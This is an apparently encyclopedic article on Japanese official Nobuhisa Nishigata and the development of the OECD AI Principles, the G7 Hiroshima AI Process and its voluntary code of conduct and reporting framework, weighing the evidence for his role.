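# Nobuhisa Nishigata on Japan's AI governance and the OECD AI Principles

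## Nishigata's career and the public record

Nobuhisa Nishigata (西潟暢央) is a Japanese government official who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from 2017 to 2021. There Nishigata helped develop the OECD AI Principles, non-binding standards that the OECD Council adopted in May 2019 and revised in May 2024. By July 2023 Nishigata was back in Tokyo, heading the division of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) that deals with the internet. Japan chaired the G7 that year, and Nishigata spoke publicly about the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

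Nobuhisa Nishigata is little known outside policy circles, but Nishigata's career helps show how governments have approached AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Most international agreements on AI so far have no legal force, and officials settle much of their wording in expert groups and working parties before a minister sees it. Nishigata has seen that process as an official in a national ministry, as a staff member of an international organisation, and later as a government delegate to that organisation. It is much harder to establish how much of any particular text Nishigata wrote.

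### The institutions and what they can do

MIC is a large domestic ministry. In *2024 MIC Minister's New Year's Greeting*, its minister, Matsumoto (2024), listed elections, fire fighting, broadcasting, the postal system and statistics among its fields, alongside information and communications. MIC has regulatory power over telecommunications and broadcasting companies but much less over AI, because several parts of the Japanese government share the subject. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, MIC published guidelines on AI research and development in 2017 and on the use of AI in 2019. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, published its own report on AI and society in 2017 and "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" in 2019. So MIC can write guidance on AI and represent Japan abroad, but it cannot settle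 the country's AI policy alone, and only parliament can turn guidance into a statute.

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It collects data, compares national policies and drafts recommendations, which its council of member states adopts. It has no court and cannot fine a government that disregards a recommendation. Its influence comes from getting many countries to accept the same definitions and aims. At a Tokyo seminar in March 2023, Karine Perset, the head of its AI unit, likewise spoke of building a large consensus that included non-member countries, according to *Report on International Trends in AI Governance* (2023), a summary by the Institute for Future Initiatives, University of Tokyo.

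The G7 is smaller and looser. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States take turns to chair it, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and it mainly produces declarations. Nishigata's undated slide deck, *Greetings from Hosting Government*, outlines the G7's work on AI in 2023. Digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April and discussed AI. The leaders then met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD, and hold discussions by the end of the year. The G7 could set the task and the deadline, while the leaders looked to the OECD for analysis.

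The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups hold sessions but don't negotiate binding rules. A session typically ends with a list of takeaways and a "call to action". Japan's network information centre, JPNIC (2025), called the IGF the primary forum of its kind for discussing internet governance and urged the United Nations to make it permanent, with stable and diverse funding. Japan hosted the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, and Nishigata's best-documented public remarks come from that meeting.

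Much of what these bodies produce on AI is soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that set out what governments expect but carry no legal penalty. Customers or a later parliament may still hold a company to these standards. Japan relies heavily on soft law. According to JD Supra's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*, a Cabinet Office report recommended using existing laws, sector rules and soft law as far as possible, and adding new regulation only where voluntary measures by businesses fall short. One current example is the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and the economy ministry first issued in April 2024. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026, and the OECD's entry *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver.1.1* ("AI governance in Japan") describes its purpose as helping businesses to recognise risks and take voluntary countermeasures. Japan's AI Promotion Act takes a similar approach.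 Under it, the government may guide and advise businesses based on its investigations, and should avoid placing heavy burdens on them, according to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*.

### From telecommunications regulation to the OECD

Nearly everything public about Nishigata's career comes from two short official biographies. One is the OECD's *Nobuhisa Nishigata*, a page on the organisation's AI policy site. The other is longer and opens the slide deck; Nishigata (2023) also attached it to a public comment to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. Neither biography is dated, but the comment's web address includes the date 20 July 2023.

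Nishigata has a bachelor's degree in agriculture from the University of Tokyo and an MBA from the Peter Drucker School of Management at Claremont Graduate University in the United States. Before 2017, Nishigata held a range of senior jobs at MIC, including work on telecommunications and broadcasting regulation and on Japan's strategies for information and communications technology (ICT). Neither biography contains dates or exact titles for this period. The biographies show that Nishigata came to AI policy through communications regulation and public administration, and they contain no sign of a career in computer science or AI research.

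From 2017 to 2021 Nishigata was an economist and policy analyst on AI at the OECD. The longer biography singles out the scoping and development of the AI Principles and the creation of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of national AI policies and data that the OECD launched in February 2020. "Scoping" was the early stage, when experts worked out what the principles should cover. Both biographies use the phrase "engaged in" or something close to it. This is normal wording for an official's résumé and could describe either a lead drafter or a member of a larger team, so it does not establish that Nishigata wrote the principles.

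Moves between MIC and the OECD are not unusual. Hokuto Nakagawa moved from MIC to the OECD secretariat as a policy analyst in August 2021 and returned to MIC in July 2024, according to a career summary in an MIC publication, Otani and Nakagawa, *政策の最前線から* ("From the frontiers of policy"). Kasumi Sugimoto, a policy analyst in the OECD's AI unit, also worked at MIC earlier, according to the OECD's *Kasumi Sugimoto*. Neither of Nishigata's biographies contains the word "secondment", but Nishigata, like Nakagawa, left MIC for a few years and then returned.

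Nakagawa writes of having worked at the OECD as an international civil servant. Someone in that position, whatever their nationality, works for the organisation and prepares material for all its members. So it would be a mistake to treat everything Nishigata did there between 2017 and 2021 as an act of the Japanese government, even if MIC had good reasons to want its people in Paris.

### Posts after the return to Tokyo

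The OECD's biography lists Nishigata's job after the OECD as "Senior Planning Officer" at MIC. The longer biography instead lists an assignment to the secretariat of MIC's Info-Communications Council, which published recommendations in June 2022 for ICT policy toward 2030 and beyond. Both may describe the same post.

The advisory council studies questions that the minister refers to it, on matters such as the circulation of information and the use of radio waves, and gives the minister its opinion, according to TCA's *情報通信政策をめぐる行政の動き* (2023), a telecommunications industry association's survey of government policy. Its secretariat consists of ministry officials who support the outside members. MIC's *情報通信審議会 総会（第54回）議事録* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 11 September 2025, lists 22 members as attending and, separately, the head of an MIC policy division as the secretariat. Officials in that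 role can have considerable influence over the text, but the June 2022 recommendations are still the council's, and it would be wrong to quote them as Nishigata's opinions.

By 20 July 2023 Nishigata was Director of the Computer Communications Division in MIC's Telecommunications Bureau. He was responsible for the operation and governance of the internet, oversight of telecommunications businesses, and strengthening and decentralising digital infrastructure such as data centres. The duties listed in his biography do not include AI, but he was also vice-chair of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance (WP-AIGO).

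WP-AIGO is the standing body in which government delegates discuss the OECD's work on AI. A vice-chair helps the chair plan and steer that work but cannot decide for the members. Vice-chairs of OECD bodies are not always ministry officials. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a professor at Chuo University, contributed to the discussion of the AI recommendation as a vice-chair of the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, according to the OECD's *Toshiya Jitsuzumi*. In taking the post, Nishigata moved from the staff who prepare papers to the delegates who comment on and approve them.

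The OECD also used "AIGO" for its earlier Expert Group on AI, the temporary group that scoped the principles and was chaired by Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister. Nishigata's vice-chairmanship relates to the later working party.

The third role in the 2023 biography was Japan's representative on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). ICANN is a private non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, so that a web address leads to the same place everywhere. Governments take part through the GAC, which advises ICANN's board on public policy. The board must consider the advice but can decline it. Japan draws its GAC representatives from MIC, and Marby (2022), then ICANN's chief executive, thanked the ministry for their active contribution. The role has little to do with AI directly, but it gave Nishigata experience of a system in which governments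 advise and engineers and companies make many of the decisions.

Nishigata's directorship had ended by 25 October 2024, when Hajime Onga gave a talk to internet providers in Kanazawa as head of MIC's データ通信課, the data communications division. English versions of the division's name vary, and the IGF's 2023 programme uses "Computer and Data Communications Division". The talk, Onga (2024), *データセンター等のデジタルインフラ整備の取組について*, covers data centres and other digital infrastructure and gives an idea of the division's daily work. Internet traffic in Japan grew by 18 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and Onga cited a private forecast that by 2030 it could reach up to 14 times its 2020 level, with generative AI among the possible causes.

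Other officials were also handling internet governance by then. At a meeting on 10 February 2025 of a Japanese group that organises activity around the IGF, the chair asked for a government report, and an official named Miyamoto answered for the data division, describing preparations for an ICANN meeting, according to the minutes (国内IGF活動活発化チーム, 2025). This does not prove that Nishigata had left the GAC or WP-AIGO, but July 2023 is the last firm date for either role. Nishigata's post in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed, and the biographies still online are not reliable evidence of it.

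### The talks, the texts and their reliability

Apart from the biographies and the ICANN comment, the material on Nishigata's AI work comes down to a few items:

- The slide deck *Greetings from Hosting Government*. The latest event in it is the Hiroshima summit of May 2023, and the title suggests that Nishigata made it for an IGF audience before or during the Kyoto meeting. Much of it consists of extracts from G7 declarations. It is good evidence of what Nishigata chose to present, and weaker evidence of what Nishigata personally thought.
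- A 90-minute round table in Kyoto on the morning of 10 October 2023, "Evolving AI, evolving governance", which staff of the International Chamber of Commerce organised. IGF (2023) lists Nishigata as a government speaker, beside people from the US State Department, the OECD, UNESCO, Microsoft and others.
- A session of the IGF's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence in the main hall the next morning. Nishigata is missing from the advertised list of speakers but appears in the IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the session's page, as a panellist for the "Government of Japan".
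- OECD publications from 2017 to 2021. The longer biography mentions "various work and publications" without a single title, which leaves Nishigata's part in any particular OECD report open.

None of these items clearly dates from after October 2023. Nishigata may well have spoken since, particularly in Japanese, but these items cannot show what Nishigata thought of the AI Guidelines for Business or the AI Promotion Act.

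The records of the Kyoto panels need the most care. Software produced the transcripts, and they contain errors, including one that gives Nishigata's first name as "Nobuo". An odd phrase may be another such error, so exact wording is weak evidence unless the surrounding sentences support it. The IGF's written report on the first panel attributes its conclusions, including praise for voluntary commitments by industry, to the panellists as a group. That praise is consistent with Japanese policy, but it can't be attributed to Nishigata from the summary alone. The report on the second panel has two paragraphs under Nishigata's name, but they are paraphrase, and the rapporteurs say they produced the text with the help of an automated reporting tool.

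An official who appears on a panel for a government usually presents that government's position and has limited freedom to depart from it. By contrast, the OECD's biography page carries a disclaimer that opinions in material on the site belong to their authors and not necessarily to the OECD or its members. Neither the official role nor the disclaimer shows what a person privately believes. When Nishigata defended Japan's preference for guidelines in Kyoto, it is safest to say that he was publicly making the government's case as a Japanese official who had worked on the OECD's principles from inside the organization.

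## From Japan's 2016 G7 proposal to the 2019 OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles grew out of a proposal Japan made before Nishigata joined the OECD. On 29 and 30 April 2016, the G7 ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu, their first meeting in 21 years. Japan chaired the meeting, and Sanae Takaichi, then the MIC minister, asked the other countries to start work on common principles for developing AI.

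### The Takamatsu proposal

MIC had prepared for this. In February 2016 a study group of 37 experts under Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, began studying what would happen as AI systems became connected to networks. The group finished an interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the ministers met, according to MIC's history of the project. As a telecommunications ministry, MIC had an obvious reason to think about AI in terms of networks. The MIC official Tsuchiya wrote in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018) that companies will provide AI services across borders through networks, so countries need to discuss them together.

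At Takamatsu Japan handed out a single page, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight draft principles for research and development:

- Transparency: people can explain and verify how the system behaves.
- User assistance: the system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to make choices.
- Controllability: humans can control the system.
- Security: the system is robust and dependable.
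- Safety: the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
- Privacy: the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
- Ethics: researchers and developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- Accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake.

Of these principles, controllability is the closest to the field of AI safety, where a central worry is that people may be unable to correct or shut down a system that does something they don't want. It differs from the principles of security and safety because a system can be dependable, and can have hurt nobody so far, while its operators have no way to stop it. But the handout has only one line on controllability, which leaves open whether the user, the operator or the developer should have control, and how much. In July 2017 MIC's experts produced a fuller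 draft for international discussion, with a ninth principle on collaboration between systems. By then the wording on controllability was weak. According to Tsuchiya's summary, developers should "pay attention to" it.

Accounts of the G7's response differ. The Japan Times reported on 29 April 2016 that Takaichi had found general support for further discussion. According to Tsuchiya, the other countries agreed to take the lead in international discussions, aiming for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. MIC's minister went further, writing in a message published in January 2017 that the principles themselves "were accepted" (ITU Association of Japan, 2017).

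The newspaper's version is the most likely. In the transcript of the closing press conference, MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi said that the G7 should work with the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and others to develop AI principles. This suggests that the ministers had not already agreed on the eight principles. In their opening remarks, the British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates who spoke next thanked Japan for reviving the meeting and talked about internet access, data flows and security, but did not mention AI. Japan had put AI on the G7's agenda, but the eight principles were still a Japanese draft.

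### Nishigata's account of 2016

Nishigata gave this account at the Kyoto round table in October 2023, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023). He said Japan was friendly to AI, though aware of some drawbacks, because its population is ageing and it needs more machines to sustain its economy and daily life. Japan proposed that the G7 discuss the risks and opportunities and arrive at a common understanding and common principles. The proposal was "very well received", so the Japanese government asked the OECD to continue the work, which led to the 2019 Principles.

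The main claim is well supported. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan Spotlight in March 2024 that the organisation's AI work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". Sheehan had some reason to be gracious to a Japanese magazine, but earlier documents also support the claim. MIC's January 2017 briefing on a public consultation, *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), has a timeline that runs from Takamatsu to an OECD foresight forum on AI in November 2016 and a later forum held jointly with the OECD. MIC and the OECD did hold a conference on AI in Paris in October 2017. G7 ministers also traced the debate back to Takamatsu in an annex to their Turin declaration of September 2017, which Tsuchiya quotes.

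Nishigata's order of events is slightly oversimplified. The Japan Times reported on 15 April 2016, before any minister could respond, that Takaichi would call for deeper discussions involving bodies such as the OECD. The Takamatsu handout also pointed to the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as models, so Japan had the OECD in mind from the start. It is also hard to know how much Japan's push mattered. The OECD's published background to the Principles starts with the 2016 forum and does not mention Japan's proposal. By the end of that year the White House, a committee of the British parliament and the engineers' association IEEE had all published on AI policy or ethics, so the OECD might well have taken up the subject anyway. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) reports that Yoichi Iida also started from 2016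 when moderating a panel in June 2025, but he and Nishigata are both former MIC officials, so his account is not independent confirmation.

Nothing in the public record connects Nishigata with the 2016 proposal. His slide deck includes photographs from Takamatsu. In Kyoto, he described what the minister proposed and what the government decided, but claimed no part in either. He may have helped prepare the Takamatsu meeting, but the evidence shows only that he later described it.

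### The expert group and the negotiation

The OECD moved from conferences to drafting in May 2018, when its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of delegates from member governments, agreed to form an expert group to scope principles. A draft recommendation was to follow in 2019. The group had more than 50 members and met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. These dates come from the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the formal name of the AI Principles.

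The OECD's list of participants includes government officials and people from Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, DeepMind, trade unions and privacy organisations. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, were also represented. Japan's two members were academics, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University and Osamu Sudoh. Sudoh had chaired MIC's study group before the Takamatsu meeting and is the clearest personal link between the Japanese draft and the OECD text. Kentaro Kotsuki, a director at MIC's policy research institute, contributed without being a member.

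Two subgroups did much of the conceptual work, one on what counts as AI and the other on the "lifecycle" of an AI system, from design, data and modelling through testing and deployment to operation and monitoring. Their results became the core of the group's published output, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. The lifecycle is useful in practice because different people are responsible at different stages. For example, the company that trains a model may have no control over how a bank later uses it.

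Governments then took over from the expert group. The committee drafted a recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after the experts met in Dubai. Wonki Min chaired both the expert group and the committee, which may have helped. Ministers adopted the text in the OECD Council on 22 May. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's account of the process does not identify which government asked for which words, so it doesn't show how much of the wording came from Japan.

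### The ten items beside Japan's eight

The text sets out five principles for everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle. AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Those involved should respect human-centred values and fairness, including human rights and the rule of law. They should make systems transparent and explainable, so that people affected by an outcome can understand and challenge it. Systems should be robust, secure and safe, even under foreseeable misuse. The fifth principle, accountability, makes those involved answerable for whether their systems work properly and for following the other four principles.

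The other five items are recommendations for governments to invest in AI research and development; foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including infrastructure and ways to share data; shape policies that help trustworthy AI move from research into use; build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and co-operate internationally.

| Japan's draft, April 2016 | Nearest match in the OECD text, May 2019 |
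|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| User assistance | No item of its own; people should be aware when they interact with AI |
| Controllability | No item of its own; "capacity for human determination" is an example of a safeguard |
| Security | Robustness, security and safety |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety |
| Privacy | One of the values under human-centred values and fairness, and one of the risks to manage |
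| Ethics | Dignity and autonomy, under human-centred values and fairness |
| Accountability | Accountability, now also for those who deploy or operate AI |

Most of Japan's ideas are in the OECD text in some form, but the overlap is weak evidence that they came from Japan, because transparency, privacy and accountability were widely accepted principles by 2019. Fumio Shimpo, a professor at Keio University, counted 97 sets of principles and guidelines in Japan and abroad that year, and reported the count in *AI原則は機能するか？* ("Do AI principles work?", 2020). Shimpo still credits MIC with starting earlier than most and with influencing the OECD.

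Japan's 2016 proposal was about AI research and development, while the OECD text also covers the use of AI and government policy. The OECD added non-discrimination, labour rights, democratic values, the environment and economic inequality, as well as all the recommendations to governments.

Controllability was cut back the most. It was a separate principle in 2016, but by 2019 only four words of it remained, in a clause about safeguards "appropriate to the context". A developer could read that clause and conclude that its product didn't need a way for a person to intervene.

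### The work of an OECD analyst

Nishigata worked in the OECD's secretariat throughout this period. The expert group's list of participants includes no secretariat staff, so his absence from it is not evidence about his role.

Such a group depends on analysts for research and paperwork. Under the OECD's 2020 plan for a later expert group, for example, the experts would agree on the scope and a survey, responses would come in over the summer, and the experts would analyse them. The secretariat would then have about a month to draft a report before it went to the OECD's policy communities. Whoever writes a draft chooses its structure and often finds the wording that lets two sides agree. But the analyst has no vote, and experts and delegates can strike out any part of the draft.

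Nishigata was probably involved in both the expert group's stage and the drafting that followed, since the longer biography mentions both scoping and development. The OECD's shorter biography mentions only "formulation", which could mean either.

### After adoption

Japan then hosted the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019, where leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles that the OECD described as "drawn from" its own. Speaking in Kyoto, Nishigata more bluntly called the G20 version more or less a copy of the OECD text. Welcoming a document is a weaker commitment than adhering to it, but within five weeks the OECD's wording had reached G20 governments outside the OECD, including those of China, India and Saudi Arabia.

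In July 2019 the OECD's digital committee decided to build on the expert group's success with a longer-lasting network of experts, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The network started in February 2020, as did the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the other project for which the biographies credit Nishigata. Twice a year, the Observatory asks national contact points to report their AI policies in a standard format, so that anyone can compare them. By January 2024 it had 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD (2024) report on how countries had implemented the Principles. That number measures how much governments report, and it counts strategies equally whether or not they were carried out or worked.

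The OECD has since changed the text twice. In November 2023 the Council revised the definition of an AI system. The old definition referred to "human-defined objectives", while the new one covers explicit or implicit objectives and adds "content" to the possible outputs so that it clearly includes generative AI. The committee had approved the new definition on 16 October in a joint session with WP-AIGO. Nishigata was a vice-chair of the working party in July 2023, but there is no public evidence that he took part in the revision.

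The broader second revision, on 3 May 2024, added misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and restored much of what the 2019 text had left out about control. "Human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination". A new clause in the OECD's current text calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The clause is more specific than anything on the Takamatsu handout. The OECD attributes the change to safety concerns and to developments such as generative AI, and nothing links it to the 2016 Japanese draft.

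The Principles had 47 adherents, including the EU, at the time of that revision, according to an OECD (2024) announcement. They are the common basis for the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of 46 countries and the EU that joined forces with the OECD in July 2024, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

### Principles without enforcement

In an article, Shimpo argues that principles without penalties might be worthless. Many Japanese companies copy their privacy policies from one another and have little reason to take them seriously, because a company that doesn't follow its own policy is not in itself breaking the law. In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published promises. Shimpo expected Japanese companies to treat AI principles the way they treat privacy policies, and proposed writing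 the principles into a basic law or legally requiring companies to publish them.

But Shimpo also found a case in which soft law had worked. When the OECD issued its privacy guidelines in 1980, many member countries had no privacy law, and the guidelines did not require them to pass one. Every member now has legislation on personal data, and countries outside the OECD have built the same eight principles into theirs. Japan named the guidelines as one of its models at Takamatsu.

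The AI Principles have started to enter law in a similar way, mostly through their definitions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, according to the OECD's implementation report. The US standards institute NIST used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its voluntary risk framework, and the British and Israeli governments drew up principles that reflect the OECD's. In the report, the OECD assesses its own Principles, partly using what governments reported about themselves. Its evidence on national AI strategies is weak because many countries would have written them without the OECD. The borrowed definitions are better evidence of the Principles' influence because anyone can compare the texts.

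When countries share a definition, a company that sells the same product in several of them can more often expect the same answer about whether that product counts as AI. But the definition only determines which systems a law can cover. The EU's legislators decided what the providers of those systems must do and what fines they face, and Sheehan likewise said that enforcement becomes possible when governments put the Principles into their own laws.

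## Interoperability and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

By early 2023 all seven G7 countries had signed up to the OECD AI Principles, but they were implementing them with different kinds of rules. The EU was working on its AI Act, a binding law, while Japan relied on guidelines and thought it too early to legislate. A company selling the same AI product in Tokyo, Paris and Toronto might have to assess and document it separately for each government. Nishigata told the Kyoto round table in October 2023 that Japan respected the EU's work but didn't want to "put more burden on the business side", according to Digital Watch's transcript. So Japan, as chair of the G7, started a discussion about interoperability, which means making different countries' AI rules work together so that complying with one set helps a firm comply with another.

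Rules can work together without being identical. At the same round table, Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official who was chairing the Council of Europe's talks on an AI convention, compared AI with engines. Countries have largely the same rules for aircraft, but they have different speed limits and don't all drive on the same side of the road. British and Japanese drivers can still use Swiss roads if they pay attention.

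Technical standards are one practical way to connect different rules. Clara Neppel of the engineers' association IEEE gave the example of a British code that protects children online. The code sets the aim, and an IEEE standard on age-appropriate design gives engineers detailed guidance on tasks such as checking a user's age. If a second country's law accepted the same standard, a company could do the engineering once for both. The IGF's report on Nishigata's panel the next day also describes technical standards as key to alignment in Japan's case.

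### The Takasaki declaration

Nishigata's slides list six themes for the digital ministers' meeting in Takasaki in April 2023, including AI, cross-border data flows and digital competition. According to the slides, the G7's working group on AI had focused on interoperability before the ministers met.

In paragraph 43 of their declaration, the ministers stressed the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks, while recognising that "like-minded approaches and policy instruments" may vary across the G7. They counted both "regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks" as tools for trustworthy AI, along with technical standards and assurance techniques (ways of checking a system, such as audits). This wording suited Japan because governments that preferred legislation were accepting guidelines as a legitimate tool. It also left the EU free to pass its law. The ministers commended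 the OECD for mapping what different frameworks have in common and said they intended to support that work.

In paragraph 48 of the declaration, the ministers endorse an action plan on interoperability (Annex 5). Nishigata's slides reproduce three of its items. The G7 would support the role of interoperable tools, try to hold a workshop or round table on them, and encourage developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles. The workshop would cover risk assessment, auditing and "potential certification schemes", as well as help for small firms and start-ups that operate internationally.

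These are modest commitments. The most useful kind of interoperability for a business would be mutual recognition, where one government accepts an audit or certificate issued under another's rules. In the items listed on the slides, the ministers agreed only to discuss certification.

Paragraph 47 is devoted to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The ministers recognise a need to take stock of it "in the near term" and plan further discussions on governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They want the OECD to consider analysing the effects of policy, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to run practical projects.

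### From the ministers to the leaders

Three weeks later the G7 leaders took up the subject in Hiroshima. Nishigata called this an "escalation to the leaders", which sometimes happens in the G7. He said Japan had been thinking more about interoperability before Takasaki. The Hiroshima AI Process focused instead on generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products.

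The leaders reused much of the ministers' text, including an almost identical list of topics and the sentence on interoperability, from which they dropped the word "like-minded". The ministers had only planned discussions, but the leaders set a deadline for them and wanted to take stock "immediately".

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the process at the summit, according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting*. An aide said Kishida thought a "guard rail" against the risks was necessary. His interest probably explains the change of subject better than the slow, technical earlier work on interoperability does. Officials then moved quickly, and on 26 May Reuters' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (2023) reported that they would hold their first working-level meeting the following week.

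The work then went through several stages:

- The OECD prepared a report for the G7 on the opportunities and risks of generative AI.
- Ministers met again in September. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) mentions capabilities for identifying AI-generated disinformation among the subjects.
- On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In the accompanying statement, the G7 (2023) told ministers to consult governments, companies and civil society beyond its own members.
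- On 1 December ministers completed a "comprehensive policy framework" consisting of the OECD report, the principles, the code and project-based cooperation. The principles now also covered all AI actors, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023).

Yoichi Iida, MIC's assistant vice-minister for international affairs, chaired the G7 working group. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) and the IGF programme (2024) both give that job title.

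Nishigata's exact role in the Hiroshima process is unclear. The biography in the slide deck he made after the Hiroshima summit does not mention the process. In Kyoto he said "we" were asking the OECD for support, which could mean Japan or the G7, but he spoke of "the G7 delegates" compiling the report as if he were not one of them. He clearly knew the process well and had permission to explain it in public, but there is no good evidence that he negotiated the text.

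### Nishigata's remarks in October 2023

Nishigata spoke in Kyoto on 10 and 11 October, about three weeks before the G7 leaders published the code of conduct. In his main remarks he named two goals: a code of conduct for organisations, and joint projects to develop tools and best practices for responsible AI. He said the delegates were working hard on a report due to the leaders by the end of the year.

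At the end of the round table, a participant from the games company Roblox asked whether the Hiroshima process would produce a guiding principle like "data free flow with trust", an idea from an earlier G20 process. Nishigata did not really answer. He contrasted the process with 2016, when Japan started the G7's discussion of AI, and called the Hiroshima process the "G7's collective effort". He said the Japanese government had begun it, but it was now an inclusive dialogue across the G7. Japan was very happy with how things were going, he said, even though some of what had happened was not what it expected in 2016.

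Digital Watch's automated summary garbles this answer and dates the Hiroshima process itself to 2016. It also describes the process as moving away from voluntary commitments. In the transcript, Nishigata mentions a "voluntary commitment" while referring back to a slide, then says the G7 discussion is shifting, but it is unclear from what to what. The G7 published a voluntary code 20 days later, so the summary is probably wrong about the move away from voluntary commitments.

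Some evidence supports Nishigata's description of a collective effort. Seth Center of the US State Department told the same round table about the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies earlier in 2023. They covered adversarial testing, information sharing, security and public disclosure, all of which are also in the Hiroshima code. The American commitments were already public, so they probably influenced the code, even if Japan set the timetable as chair.

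Only summaries exist of the second panel, on 11 October. According to the IGF's report, Nishigata said the G7 discussions centred on a code of conduct for the private sector, and that governance should be flexible enough for each government to adapt it to its needs. He suggested that the panel's own report on AI could bring perspectives from the Global South into the G7's work. Another summary mentions "hard negotiations" and some discussion of watermarking, hiding a signal in AI output so that software can recognise it later. It also describes Nishigata as arguing for a loose AI treaty. The IGF's report doesn't mention a treaty, and software helped to write both texts, so the treaty may not have been Nishigata's idea.

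### The eleven principles

The guiding principles and the code have the same eleven headings, and the code gives more detail under each. Both are voluntary. The summary in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, can be arranged as follows:

- **Risk:** identify and reduce risks during development, and monitor vulnerabilities after release.
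- **Openness:** report publicly on systems, share information with others, and adopt policies for governance and risk management.
- **Protection:** invest in security, help people to identify AI-generated content, and put safeguards on the data that goes into a system.
- **Wider aims:** carry out safety research, use AI on global challenges, and develop technical standards.

The items on testing, incidents and security matter most for AI safety. The code recommends testing by company staff and independent outsiders, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It also recommends that developers watch for incidents and misuse after release and share what they learn with other companies and governments. Its security recommendations cover insiders as well as hackers, and include protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the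 weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

But the code doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a company from releasing a model. Two developers could both follow it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

The code is also addressed to developers. Owen Larter of Microsoft pointed out in Kyoto that a company building an application on someone else's model can remove or bypass the model's safeguards. He welcomed progress on the code but wanted to extend it to deployers, the organisations that put AI systems into use.

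### Reports and who checks them

The code is voluntary, so it has little effect if nobody can tell who follows it. In March 2024, under Italy's chairmanship, G7 ministers agreed in Trento to develop, with the OECD's support, ways of monitoring the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, and the OECD launched the finished reporting framework in February 2025.

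An organisation that takes part answers questions about its own practices. The current version has seven themes, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 article:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. public reporting on AI systems;
4. internal governance and handling incidents;
5. showing where content came from;
6. research and investment;
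7. human and global interests.

The OECD publishes each participant's answers in full under that participant's name. It checks that the answers are complete but does not assess or verify their substance, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Participants also appear on a public list, which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025). If a company reports that outside experts test its models, readers therefore learn that it is willing to say so in public, but not whether the tests were any good.

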